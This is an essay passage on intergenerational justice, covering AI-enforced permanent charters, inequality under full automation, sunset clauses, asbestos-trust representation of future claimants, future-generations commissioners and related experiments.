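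The first step, giving AI the intended goals, may be the hardest because developers cannot yet do it reliably. If a system's interpretation of its constitution were slightly wrong, the system would preserve the error. But a regime that eventually ends can still exploit people. If it lasts from 2100 to 2400, someone born in 2150 can never change it.

### Ten times richer, without a vote

Suppose a council of a hundred people gains control of the AI that runs a country's army and police. Average income in the country is $20,000 a year. The council has the AI enforce a charter under which the council and the heirs it chooses will govern forever, and everyone else, in every later generation, will receive $200,000 a year. The automated economy produces $220,000 a year per person, of which the council keeps $20,000.

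Later people are $180,000 a year better off than people today. But they are $20,000 worse off than they would be in the same economy under a government they could dismiss, and they have lost the vote. The second comparison is the right one if AI would have made them rich without the charter. The council cannot compensate people for losing the vote with money they would have had anyway.

The council has a better defence if the charter made the wealth possible, perhaps by preventing a civil war. People would then get something in return for the vote, and many would accept the deal. But they would also be accepting it for all their descendants, who may want different things and could not renegotiate it.

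The deal is also riskier than the income suggests. Say each generation of rulers has a 5% chance of turning cruel. If voters can remove cruel rulers within a generation, about one generation in twenty suffers. If nobody can remove them and the cruelty persists once it begins, the chance that the regime has turned cruel is 40% after ten generations and 92% after fifty. An income of $200,000 would do little for people held in its prison camps. The charter could ban cruelty, but its drafters would have to foresee every form of it, because later people could not add what they missed.

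The charter gives the council money and freedom from elections. Both depend on later people being unable to renegotiate, so this is a fairly clear case of exploitation. The usual objection, that later generations cannot benefit earlier ones, is weak here because the council's living heirs collect the money. The original rulers might even collect it themselves. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind, or trains an AI to imitate him closely, and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a ruler would overlap with every later generation.

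Now suppose the council takes no money, governs honestly and sincerely believes that elections end in disaster. Brouwer discusses a kindly master who owns a slave but never interferes with her. Republican philosophers, who define freedom as independence from arbitrary power, say that she is unfree because he could interfere whenever he liked. People under the honest council are in much the same position. But on Brouwer's account, exploiting people means gaining from dominating them, and this council gains little. Having power, and even enjoying it, is not enough of a gain, because otherwise every parent who liked being obeyed would be exploiting their children. It is more accurate to say that the honest council wrongs later people by dominating them.

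An AI enforcer raises a difficulty for this view of domination. Brouwer follows the political theorist Frank Lovett, who holds that power is arbitrary only if no procedure constrains it. A university librarian can stop a student from graduating over unreturned books, but does not dominate the student, because rules limit the librarian's power. An AI that enforces a charter to the letter is at least as rule-bound as any librarian, yet it would be odd to conclude that its subjects are free. The relevant difference seems to be that a university can change its library rules. Mulkeen (2025) proposes a role-based model of domination between generations, and thinking about roles helps here because an office can outlast everyone who designed it. If later people cannot alter the office, it matters less that its holder follows the rules.

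### Values that serve later people, or the dead

A whole generation might also entrench its values, perhaps without meaning to. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that values and institutions sustain each other, and cites evidence that medieval self-government still affects civic life in Italian cities. AI that faithfully reflects people's present preferences would strengthen the values and, through them, the institutions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that AI systems could still be enforcing the values of 2026 in 2050, after people's moral views had changed.

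People could also make values permanent deliberately. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AIs whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. He recalls the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. If morality advances in the same way, choosing the next generation's values could stop moral progress.

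Later people would lose the chance to correct their ancestors' mistakes, which could be a terrible loss. If people in 1700 had been able to make their views on slavery and the status of women permanent, we would still be bound by them. But it is hard to see what the earlier generation gains. People who entrench a ban on torture do it to protect those who come later, and will be dead for most of the time it applies. If they entrench something harmful by mistake, they wrong their successors without exploiting them.

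Not all founders are so unselfish. Wealthy people in medieval England endowed chantries, where priests were to sing masses for the founder's soul, often in perpetuity. A founder like this needs later people to exist and do as he asked. Parliament dissolved the chantries in 1547, but an AI enforcer might have kept the masses going to this day. A generation that made its successors worship its heroes forever would be using them, unlike one that permanently banned torture. One test is whether the founders would still want the rule if they learned that it did later people no good.

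Vrousalis could answer that the dead cannot enjoy any of this. But the living can enjoy the assurance that it will happen, and some would pay a great deal for that assurance. This benefit is real but small compared with $20,000 per person, so "exploitation" describes the case less well.

### Owners who never have to sell

The gain from perpetual ownership is much easier to measure. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel describe an economy in which machines can do all the work. Today, extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so wages rise when the rich accumulate capital. Under full automation, accumulating capital would no longer raise wages, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

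Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. Trammell and Patel think income inequality after full automation might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same returns and paid the same tax rate. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. In practice the rich would probably save more and earn better returns, so the gap would keep growing. A family that earns 10% a year on its wealth and reinvests half of that is about 130 times richer after a century, while a family that spends it all is no richer and one that starts with nothing has nothing to reinvest.

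Great fortunes have often ended when an heir squandered them. Family trusts already make this harder by limiting how quickly descendants can spend the money, and AI trustees could make such limits almost unbreakable.

Roemer's test helps show why this looks like exploitation. In a society of 100 people whose machines produce 1,000 a year, 5 people inherit all the machines and keep 900, and the other 95 share a public dividend of 100. If the 95 could leave with an equal share of the machines per person, they would have 950 and the owners 50, so the 95 would do better and the owners worse, as Roemer requires. The owners also dominate the others if nobody can change the rules of ownership. The result depends on whether equal shares are fair, which an heir whose ancestors saved for a century would dispute.

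Unlike a factory owner, who needs workers, an owner of robots may need nobody. If the 95 do no work and pay no rent, "excluded" describes them more naturally than "exploited". "Exploited" fits better when owners charge later people for things nobody made, such as land or sunlight in space. The owners' income then comes from people who could have used these things freely if someone earlier had not claimed them forever.

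Such claims last only as long as somebody enforces them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology business writer Ben Thompson doubts that today's property laws would remain stable in a world where AI did everything. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because society would no longer need to reward hard work, although owners could move their capital abroad more quickly than now. They recommend taxing large inheritances in particular. Even a large fortune is not locked in if a legislature can tax it, so permanent ownership depends on permanent control of the law, as in the council's charter.

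### Terms that run out

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years, close to Jefferson's 19, unless people reauthorise them. If AI packed decades of change into a year or two, the period could be measured in computation instead of years. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries joined the United States more readily because the first terms were not final.

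Intelsat's members could bargain when the interim terms expired, but later people could not if the old rulers stayed in charge whenever a vote failed. The default at expiry should therefore not favour whoever already holds power. Rulers might also design the voters. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship with advanced AI might need no surveillance, because its citizens would be made to support it. Their support would be no better evidence that the regime is fair than the slave boy's gladness to exist is evidence that the contract is fair. Without limits on designing people's preferences, an expiry date might achieve nothing.

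AI could also enforce the expiry dates. The system that keeps the council in power could instead make sure a free vote takes place every 20 years, even if the government at the time wants to cancel it.

Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, objects that Jefferson's scheme still binds people who never consented, such as those who reach voting age just after a vote. With a 19-year cycle, someone who turns 18 the day after a vote would be almost 37 at the next one. People under the council's charter would never get to vote on it.

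Some resources have no owner yet, so people can delay dividing them up. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and almost everything else that people could ever use lies outside the solar system. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, their first owners may keep them indefinitely. Letting the first to arrive keep them would favour whoever is strongest when settlement begins, and an auction would favour whoever is richest. MacAskill suggests making any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, or adopting restrictions that apply once the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Governments would give up little by agreeing to this now, while nobody can take these resources. But the agreement would have to hold, because whoever broke it first could end up owning them permanently.

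### Promises worth keeping forever

Some commitments seem too important to expire. Hardly anyone would want to put the ban on slavery to a vote every 20 years and risk losing. MacAskill notes that it can even seem reckless *not* to lock in your values, since fascists might take over later, though a fascist could reason the same way about democrats.

Unlike the council's charter, a permanent ban on slavery protects people's ability to object to the terms they live under, an ability slaves lack. So do the right to vote and a ban on designing obedient citizens. It is reasonable to make rules like these permanent and let most others expire. This would leave out some good rules, such as a ban on torturing animals, which does not protect anyone's ability to object. The living would have to rely on persuading their successors, who might know better, to keep those rules.

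Entrenchment has also protected slavery. Article V of the US Constitution ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it.

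## Asbestos victims who did not yet know they would fall ill

American courts have had to decide whether a settlement can bind people who do not yet know that they have a claim. Most of these people breathed in asbestos, a mineral fibre used in insulation. It can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the lungs, but some of the diseases take as long as 40 years to appear. A committee of federal judges reported in 1991 that people knew of the danger in the 1930s, millions of Americans inhaled the fibres in the 1940s and 1950s, the injuries began to show in the 1960s, and the lawsuits followed in the 1970s.

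Suppose a shipyard worker inhaled asbestos in 1950 and fell ill in 1990. By then, earlier victims may have collected all the money the manufacturer and its insurers had. In 1980 he could have asked for some of it to be set aside for people who would fall ill later, but he felt healthy and may not have known that he had ever handled asbestos.

The manufacturer wants to buy a future victim's right to sue, because few investors will put money into a company that faces an unknown number of lawsuits. Future asbestos victims therefore have something the company needs, unlike most of the people whom AI developers put at risk. The company would like to pay as little as possible for that right.

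### Lawyers with other clients

In 1993 twenty former asbestos manufacturers tried to settle these claims in bulk. They approached lawyers who already represented thousands of people with pending lawsuits, and said they would resist settling those lawsuits without "some kind of protection for the future". The lawyers then negotiated on behalf of future claimants, none of whom had hired them. When that deal was close, the companies settled the pending cases too, promising more than $200 million in one agreement alone.

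The future claimants' settlement covered everyone who had not yet sued and who had worked with the companies' asbestos or had a family member who had. There were hundreds of thousands of these people, perhaps millions. Someone with mesothelioma would normally get between $20,000 and $200,000, with no adjustment for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, after thirty years $200,000 would buy only what $82,000 bought at the start. The companies could withdraw after ten years, but nearly all the claimants were bound forever.

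In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected the settlement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that people who are already ill want generous payments at once, while people who have only been exposed want an ample fund that keeps up with inflation. Nine named plaintiffs had represented the whole class, and nobody had negotiated solely for those who had only been exposed. The Court also thought that the claimants' illnesses, work histories and legal rights differed too much for a single class action.

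Ginsburg also argued that the class had no bargaining power, even though lawyers represented it in the negotiations. Lawyers who can only settle a case cannot press for a better offer by threatening to go to trial.

Class members had three months to opt out. Casimir Balonis had worked around asbestos in the late 1940s, and his doctors diagnosed mesothelioma in May 1994, after the deadline. When he and his wife sued in Maryland, they faced a contempt charge for defying the order that protected the settlement. He died in October 1996. Some class members could not have opted out even in principle, because they were the future spouses and children of asbestos victims. Failing to opt out is poor evidence of agreement when people don't know they have the choice. The justices did not rule on whether the notice was adequate, but they doubted that any notice could be for a class like this.

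Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, thought the majority underrated the need for a settlement. Only 39 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation reached victims, and the rest went on lawyers and other costs. The settlement would have paid about $1.3 billion to perhaps 100,000 people in its first ten years, and the companies had agreed to waive their legal defences. Breyer also suggested that elderly claimants might not care much about inflation decades away. He was right that the courts were serving victims badly, but a settlement can be better than a slow and expensive lawsuit and still be worse than what an independent negotiator would have obtained.

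### Half a million dollars from Fibreboard

Fibreboard was mainly a timber company, but it had made asbestos products from the 1920s until 1971. In August 1993, its negotiators agreed to settle an estimated 186,000 future claims for $1.535 billion, and no class member could opt out. Insurers would pay nearly all of the money. Fibreboard would contribute $500,000, roughly 0.2% of its net worth of about $235 million.

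The companies defended this as a way to share a limited fund. If there is too little money for everyone, a court may stop the first claimants from taking it all. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court accepted this principle but rejected the settlement by seven votes to two. It ruled that the settling parties had to show that something other than their own agreement limited the fund. It also held that present and future claimants needed separate lawyers, since some future claimants had not been born.

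The lawyers for the class had 45,000 other clients with claims against Fibreboard. Those clients would be paid in full only if the class settlement went through or the company resolved a dispute with its insurers. The lawyers therefore had a strong reason to accept any class settlement that a judge might approve, even if a better one was possible. Breyer, dissenting, thought it did not matter greatly whether a $30 claim settled for $15 or $20 if the alternative might be much worse. The majority replied that the difference was crucial. That $5 difference corresponds to the surgeon's extra $48,000.

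Three years earlier, an appeals court had approved the same settlement in *Flanagan v. Ahearn* (1996), over a dissent by Judge Jerry Smith. Smith wrote that Fibreboard had picked a class "uniquely vulnerable to exploitation", and that its victims were the only people absent from the bargaining table. Class counsel were to receive $43.7 million, and Fibreboard's share price rose sharply. Smith also noted that one of the lawyers had helped negotiate the Amchem settlement, where he had obtained 50% more for his own clients than for the class.

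Smith's word is apt. Fibreboard needed the future claimants' claims in order to gain, and it gained because they could not refuse. The lawyers and the clients who had fallen ill early also profited. Victims can thus benefit from the exploitation of later victims, usually without knowing it.

### A trust and someone to speak for future claimants

Congress had already given companies in bankruptcy another route in 1994, when it added section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. The section lets a company transfer its asbestos liabilities to a trust, which the company funds with its own shares and a promise of future payments. The trust must own a majority of the voting shares, or be entitled to take them if specified events occur, so a company cannot keep almost all of its net worth, as Fibreboard did.

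In return, a judge orders everyone with a present or future asbestos claim to seek payment from the trust, not the company. The order can also protect the company's insurers, owners and directors. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 524* requires at least 75% of the present claimants who vote to approve the plan. Future claimants have no vote, so the court appoints a legal representative to protect their rights. The judge must also find that the order is fair and equitable to future claimants, given what the protected parties have contributed. Finally, the judge must find that the trust can be expected to pay similar present and future claims "in substantially the same manner".

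A representative can also receive notice for unknown creditors. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, a federal appeals court observed in 2000 that courts often appoint someone to do this and to represent the creditors' interests.

But the section does not give the representative a veto over new plans. The representative can object and try to persuade the judge, while one more than a quarter of the present claimants can block a plan. Congress did require that the representative had not objected to the older plans it approved retroactively. Extending that condition to new plans would give future claimants bargaining power closer to that of present claimants.

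### From 100% to 5%

Congress modelled section 524(g) on the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville, once a dominant American asbestos producer. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust with about $2.2 billion took over its liabilities in 1988. Planners expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's life and thought it could pay them all in full.

More than 100,000 claims arrived within a year. Mark Lederer, the trust's chief financial officer, told the US Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (2005) that in 1990 the courts found the trust could not pay everyone, and it stopped nearly all payments until 1995. It then paid 10% of the value of each claim, and in 2001 it cut this to 5% for claims filed after about October 2000. Drugwatch, a commercial site for people seeking compensation, puts the 2025 figure at 5.1%.

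| When the trust paid or received the claim | Share paid | Payment on a claim valued at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before the 1990 freeze | 100% | $200,000 |
| Paid from 1995, if filed before about October 2000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Filed after about October 2000 | 5% | $10,000 |
| 2025 rate | 5.1% | $10,200 |

In 2002 the trust raised the standard value of a mesothelioma claim from $200,000 to $350,000, which offset most of the last cut in the percentage it paid. A patient paid at 5% then got $17,500, compared with $20,000 a few years earlier. Either sum is still a small fraction of what the first claimants received for the same disease.

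The case for the first cut is nevertheless very strong. The US District Court's ruling in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995) includes the trust's projections with and without the cut. If the trust had kept paying in full, it would have run out of money in 2000 after paying 71,641 claims, leaving 432,280 with nothing. At the reduced rate, it could pay something on all 503,921. It would also pay out about $5 billion in total instead of $2.6 billion, partly because it would spend far less on litigation and could keep its money invested for longer.

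Those projections were also too optimistic. They assumed that the trust could raise its payments to 13.6% after 1997 and would receive about half a million claims by 2049, but it had already received over 690,000 by September 2005. Because the trust based each share on a mistaken forecast, even a rule of equal shares favoured people who filed early.

Not all the early claimants were seriously ill. In 1983 the epidemiologist Alexander Walker predicted 45,000 claims by 2009, but warned that the number could exceed 600,000 if lawyers filed for people with only minimal changes on their X-rays. Lawyers did file for such people, and Lederer says that hundreds of thousands of claims for people with no impairment, worth $600 to $2,500 each, inundated the trust. In 2002 the trust tightened its medical criteria for most diseases. A representative of future claimants therefore has to watch how the trust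 defines an injury as well as what percentage it pays.

Forecasts can also be too high. By 2005, claims for diseases other than cancer were 22% below the 2001 forecast. A trust that relies on a high forecast may pay too little at first, but it can send claimants or their heirs a supplement later. If it pays too much, it would struggle to recover the money from dying people. That is a good reason to start with a low percentage, although some claimants will die before the supplement arrives.

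### Who chooses the representative

In practice the bankrupt company usually proposes the representative, and its estate pays the fees. The company needs the votes of present claimants to pass its plan, so it has little reason to propose someone known for demanding large reserves for future claimants. A lawyer who hopes for more such appointments has a reason to avoid that reputation. The representative is then rather like the unconscious patient's brother, who is also the surgeon's business partner.

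Courts have tried to limit the problem. In 2022 a federal appeals court held in the bankruptcy of Imerys, a talc supplier, that a representative must be independent of the other parties and loyal only to future claimants. But it upheld the appointment of James Patton, whose law firm was representing some of Imerys's insurers in another dispute. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 524(g)* summarises a later ruling in which a court required a separate representative for people with claims against Imerys's Italian company, because the company had sold talc around the world and these claimants were a different group from the North American ones.

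Patton has also defended the system in print. Green, Patton and Harron argue in *Future Claimant Trusts and "Channeling Injunctions" to Resolve Mass Tort Environmental Liability* that such trusts offer significant advantages to companies and claimants, and they propose using them for environmental contamination. Patton knows the work well, but he also stands to benefit if there is more of it.

Objectors in another case complained that lawyers for present claimants would sit on the committee advising the trust. The courts rejected the complaint, Mondaq reports, and one found the record "devoid of any evidence" of unequal treatment. That is only partly reassuring, because unequal treatment may not show until the trust runs short of money years later. Judges do sometimes refuse a plan. In 2013 an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain, reversed the approval of Plant Insulation's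 plan because it did not comply with section 524(g).

Changes in payment percentages could show whether representatives are effective. If representatives pressed hard enough and forecasters had no bias, trusts should raise their percentages about as often as they cut them. Manville's two cuts are not a good sign, and neither is the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's (2023) notice that it had cut its payment percentage from 8% to 7% after consulting its legal representative and advisory committee. But these are only two trusts, and poor forecasts could explain the cuts as well as weak representation. A fair test would cover all the trusts. There were 60 by 2011, with about $37 billion in total assets, according to the GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

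The defenders' best reply is that without the trusts, many later victims would find the fund empty. The Manville projections strongly support this, but they do not show that 5% is fair, since a payment can be better than nothing and still be unfair. Victims who receive 5% because the company had too little money for everyone have a complaint against the company. If the payment is that low because earlier claimants took more than an equal share, later victims also have a complaint about how the trust divided the money.

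### Releasing the Sacklers

Section 524(g) covers only asbestos, but for years companies with other liabilities sought similar orders. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, but its owners, members of the Sackler family, did not. They offered up to $6 billion in return for an order that would stop people from suing them over opioids, including people who had not agreed to the plan. The Justice Department argued in its brief to the Supreme Court that the Bankruptcy Code does not authorise such an order without the consent of the people whose claims it would block.

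In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the Court agreed by five votes to four. The majority said section 524(g) showed that Congress knows how to allow such orders and had done so only for asbestos. The dissenters feared that victims would lose the Sacklers' money, but the family later offered more. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, under which people who do not consent can still sue the Sacklers. Other things changed in the meantime, but the episode suggests that a right to refuse can increase a settlement even when few people use it.

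Since the ruling, it matters whether a product contained asbestos. In May 2025 a court in Texas held that it had to decide whether one company's talc contained asbestos before it could tell whether a trust under section 524(g) was feasible. For products without asbestos, nobody can release the owners of a bankrupt company from future victims' claims without the victims' consent. This protects the claims, but people who do not yet know they will fall ill cannot consent, so rich owners who want to be free of all future lawsuits have less reason to pay into a fund for them.

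### What an asbestos trust depends on

A trust works only for harm that can be traced to its source. Mesothelioma is rare among people not exposed to asbestos, and a claimant can often show where he worked and whose products were there. A farmer who loses a harvest in 2150 could not show which company's emissions were responsible. A trust might work for injuries from AI that investigators can link to a particular system, but it would do little for people whose institutions had slowly stopped being accountable to them.

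Compensation also requires money that the company cannot spend on something else. Manville's trust received most of the company's shares as well as insurance money, and it could keep paying for decades because judges made sure that nobody bypassed it. A promise to compensate people in 2200 would need a court that still existed then and had power over whoever held the assets. Somebody would also have to be alive to claim, so no such trust could help after human extinction.

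Unlike distant generations, most future asbestos claimants were already alive and had already inhaled the fibres. Manufacturers had also mostly stopped making the products, so forecasters could at least try to estimate how many claimants there would be. The non-identity problem hardly arises for them, since a man who worked in a shipyard would have existed whether or not his employer gave him a mask.

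Even so, these workers got representatives only after they had worked in the dust. Lawyers in the 1990s could argue only about compensation, such as whether a dying man should get 5% or 10% of his claim. The 1995 ruling found that Manville and other sellers had long known of the danger and failed to warn people properly. A representative with the power to demand warnings and masks in the 1940s could have done far more for these workers than anyone negotiating for them fifty years later.

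## Commissioners and stand-ins for future generations

Future asbestos victims got a representative only after the damage was done, but some governments have appointed people to speak for later generations while laws are still being written. Israel, Hungary and Wales each set up an office for this, with quite different powers.

| Office | Who chose its head | Strongest power | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
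| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | The Speaker of parliament | Holding up a bill while preparing an opinion on it | Lapsed in 2006 |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | Parliament, by a two-thirds majority | Investigating complaints, joining lawsuits and seeking to suspend harmful official decisions | Reduced to a deputy's post by a law of 2011 |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Welsh ministers | Making recommendations that public bodies must follow or explain why not | Still operating |

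### Why the stronger offices did not last

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commission in 2001, and a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, led it. Shoham could demand information from ministries and comment on bills that might affect later generations. He had no veto, but he could ask for enough time to prepare his opinion. If a finance minister has to pass a budget by 31 December, a request for another month is a serious threat. Shoham could therefore create difficulties for a government that ignored future people, which they cannot do themselves. This influence is hard to trace, because a ministry that amends a bill to avoid a delay has no reason to say so.

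When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Members had complained about the cost and felt that the commission had too much power to interfere in their work.

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. Three years later, Viktor Orbán's government, which had the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution, merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. The commissioner became a deputy who has to persuade the head of that office before it can take a case to the Constitutional Court.

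The deputy has still had some influence. In 2018 parliament passed a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. Gyula Bándi, who was then the deputy, had warned against it. The president referred the bill to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down, relying on a clause in the new constitution that requires the state to preserve natural resources for future generations. Hungary had weakened the office representing future generations but strengthened their constitutional protection, which was useful because a court could enforce it, as in the German climate ruling.

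In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a commissioner, who advises them and reviews their work but cannot stop a project. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan to spend well over £1 billion on a motorway around Newport that would cross protected wetlands. A planning inspector recommended the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so Howe's objection was at most one influence among several.

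The second commissioner, Derek Walker, took over in 2023. In a report in April 2025, ten years after the Act, he argued that public bodies were not applying it quickly or consistently enough. The model still attracts interest in other countries. The Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice's *Intergenerational Solidarity*, for example, calls for a Future Generations Commissioner in Ireland.

The weakest of the three offices, the Welsh one, has lasted, probably because ministers appoint the adviser themselves and may overrule the advice, so they have had less reason to get rid of the post. A commissioner's power to delay is less secure because it comes from the legislators whom the delays annoy, and they can take it back, whereas a trade union can strike whether or not the employer approves of its leaders. Three offices are too few to prove this explanation.

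### The United Nations declaration

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. It commits governments to take the needs of future generations into account and to make more use of long-term forecasting. It is not binding, and it creates no body that could object on future people's behalf. The members took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations, who would promote the declaration, and agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. In 2025, SOIF, a British organisation that promotes long-term policymaking, was still stressing the need to implement the declaration.

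The declaration mentions the benefits and risks of new technologies, but most of what the members agreed about AI is in another annex to the same pact, the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025, the General Assembly followed up on the compact by setting up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is meant to assess evidence without telling governments what to do. Its work may inform negotiations about the risks AI poses to future generations, but the panel does not represent those generations in them.

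### Giving the future a seat at the table

In 2014 researchers at Kochi University of Technology in Japan tested whether a stand-in makes any difference. Each "generation" was a group of three students, who had ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A gave them 3,600 yen to share and option B gave 2,700. If they chose A, both options would be worth 900 yen less to every later group. Five groups that all chose A would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, or 9,000 yen in total, compared with 13,500 if they all chose B.

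In some groups, one student drew a card with instructions to negotiate as a stand-in for the groups that would come later. The student's pay still depended on what the present group earned. Of the groups with a stand-in, 21 of 35 (60%) chose the sustainable option B, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) without one.

The stand-ins also changed other people's minds. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the ordinary members in their groups favoured B, compared with 28% of members in groups without a stand-in. But 10 of the 33 stand-ins whose final position the researchers could identify favoured A themselves, although the most they could personally gain in the game was a few hundred yen.

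The students may have been trying to please the professors who gave them their instructions. They could also see the next group in the waiting room, which made the future less abstract than it usually is. The 60 groups formed only 12 chains, and each group knew what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so their choices were not independent.

Later results are mixed. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran the game in Bangladesh. Rural participants chose the sustainable option much more often than urban participants, and adding a stand-in had no effect on the urban participants.

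*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey experiment in Taiwan. Asking half of the respondents to imagine themselves as members of a future generation raised their probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme by 11%. But their answers did not commit them to paying the tax. Kuo and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which the same exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

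Several Japanese towns and cities have tried the method in their planning. According to FDSD, a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, the method has influenced policy in Kyoto, Suita, Uji and Yahaba, and Yahaba has set up a Future Strategy Office. The residents taking part have more at stake than students in a laboratory, but without similar towns for comparison, it is hard to know what they would have decided without it.

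### When voting protects later groups

A vote can protect future generations without anyone speaking for them, if enough voters care about them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

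When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their sustainable share of 10. But only 4 of the 18 pools that had a second generation were still full when it arrived, and none lasted to the fourth. A minority was enough to ruin a pool. If three people take 10 each and two take 20 each, the total is 70, which is more than the sustainable 50.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much everyone would take, and applied the median vote to all five members. Three members who voted for 10 could now outvote two who voted for 20, so the group took 50 in total. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back but did not want to be the only ones doing so.

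Far fewer pools survived in another version, where only three members voted and were bound by the result, while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on people's actual choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations if the vote bound all five members, but only 1.5% did if it bound three. FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records a successful replication in 2018.

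Voting rarely favored the sustainable option in the Japanese game. *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (2020) reports an experiment in which 144 students voted between options A and B without discussing them. Their votes would have led groups to choose the sustainable option 9% of the time. Giving one member of each group a second vote, to cast on behalf of later groups, raised this to 15%, and giving everyone such a vote raised it to 17%. About half of these extra votes went to the sustainable option.

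In the pool game, most people were willing to leave enough for others, and the vote let them restrain the rest. In the Japanese game, most players preferred the extra money, and voting let them take it. Majority rule therefore protects future people only from a selfish minority. A stand-in may do better against a selfish majority, because it is harder to take 900 yen from someone who objects in person.

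Merely reading letters from imagined future people seems to have less effect. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents either a factual climate report or AI-written letters in the voice of someone living in 2050. For some parents, that person was their own child, with the right name and home town. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity, and letters in the voice of the parents' own children worked no better than those from strangers.

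The analysis excluded nearly a third of participants because they had not read both of the futures described. That left 659 people who saw the report and 480 who heard from their own child, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. Still, the result suggests that making people feel for later generations is not enough to give those generations any power. A letter gives them no way to reject an offer. If an AI negotiated on their behalf, whoever wrote its instructions would have a lot of control over what it accepted.

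*Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments with over 3,000 people, one of which involved Japanese and Chinese nationality. People chose more sustainably when future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when outsiders would. A national commissioner may therefore find it easier to defend the nation's own descendants than those of other nations.

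### Whom nobody elected and nobody can dismiss

Elected representatives answer to the people who chose them. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, points out that future generations cannot authorise anyone to act for them or punish a bad representative at the next election. If Walker neglects people living in 2150, they cannot vote him out. The court-appointed representative of future claimants in an asbestos bankruptcy has a similar problem, but some of those claimants fall ill within a few years and can then complain to the same court.

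A representative of future generations also has to guess what they want. The people of Newport in 2080 may be glad to have their wetlands, or they may have bad traffic and wish that Howe had lost the argument over the road. Two equally honest and well-informed commissioners could therefore have disagreed about whether to build it.

One reply draws on *Changing Perspectives on Natural Resource Heritage, Human Rights, and Intergenerational Justice* (Skillington 2018), which argues that we cannot be sure what later people will consider a good life, but we know they will need clean water, breathable air and habitable land. Skillington thinks their shared interest in these resources is strong enough to impose duties on people living now. An official can defend such interests without instructions, much as a guardian can insist that a baby be fed.

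This works for basic needs, so a commissioner can confidently oppose poisoning a river, but it does not work for most political disputes. The commissioner cannot infer from shared needs whether later people would rather inherit a smaller public debt or better railways, or how the living should share the gains from a new technology with them. In Rendall's terms, basic interests help the representative to demand that later people get enough, but not to work out their fair share. If the commissioner decides such questions anyway, voters can reasonably object that an unelected official is presenting a political opinion as the wishes of people who cannot contradict it.

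### Reserved seats or a right to delay

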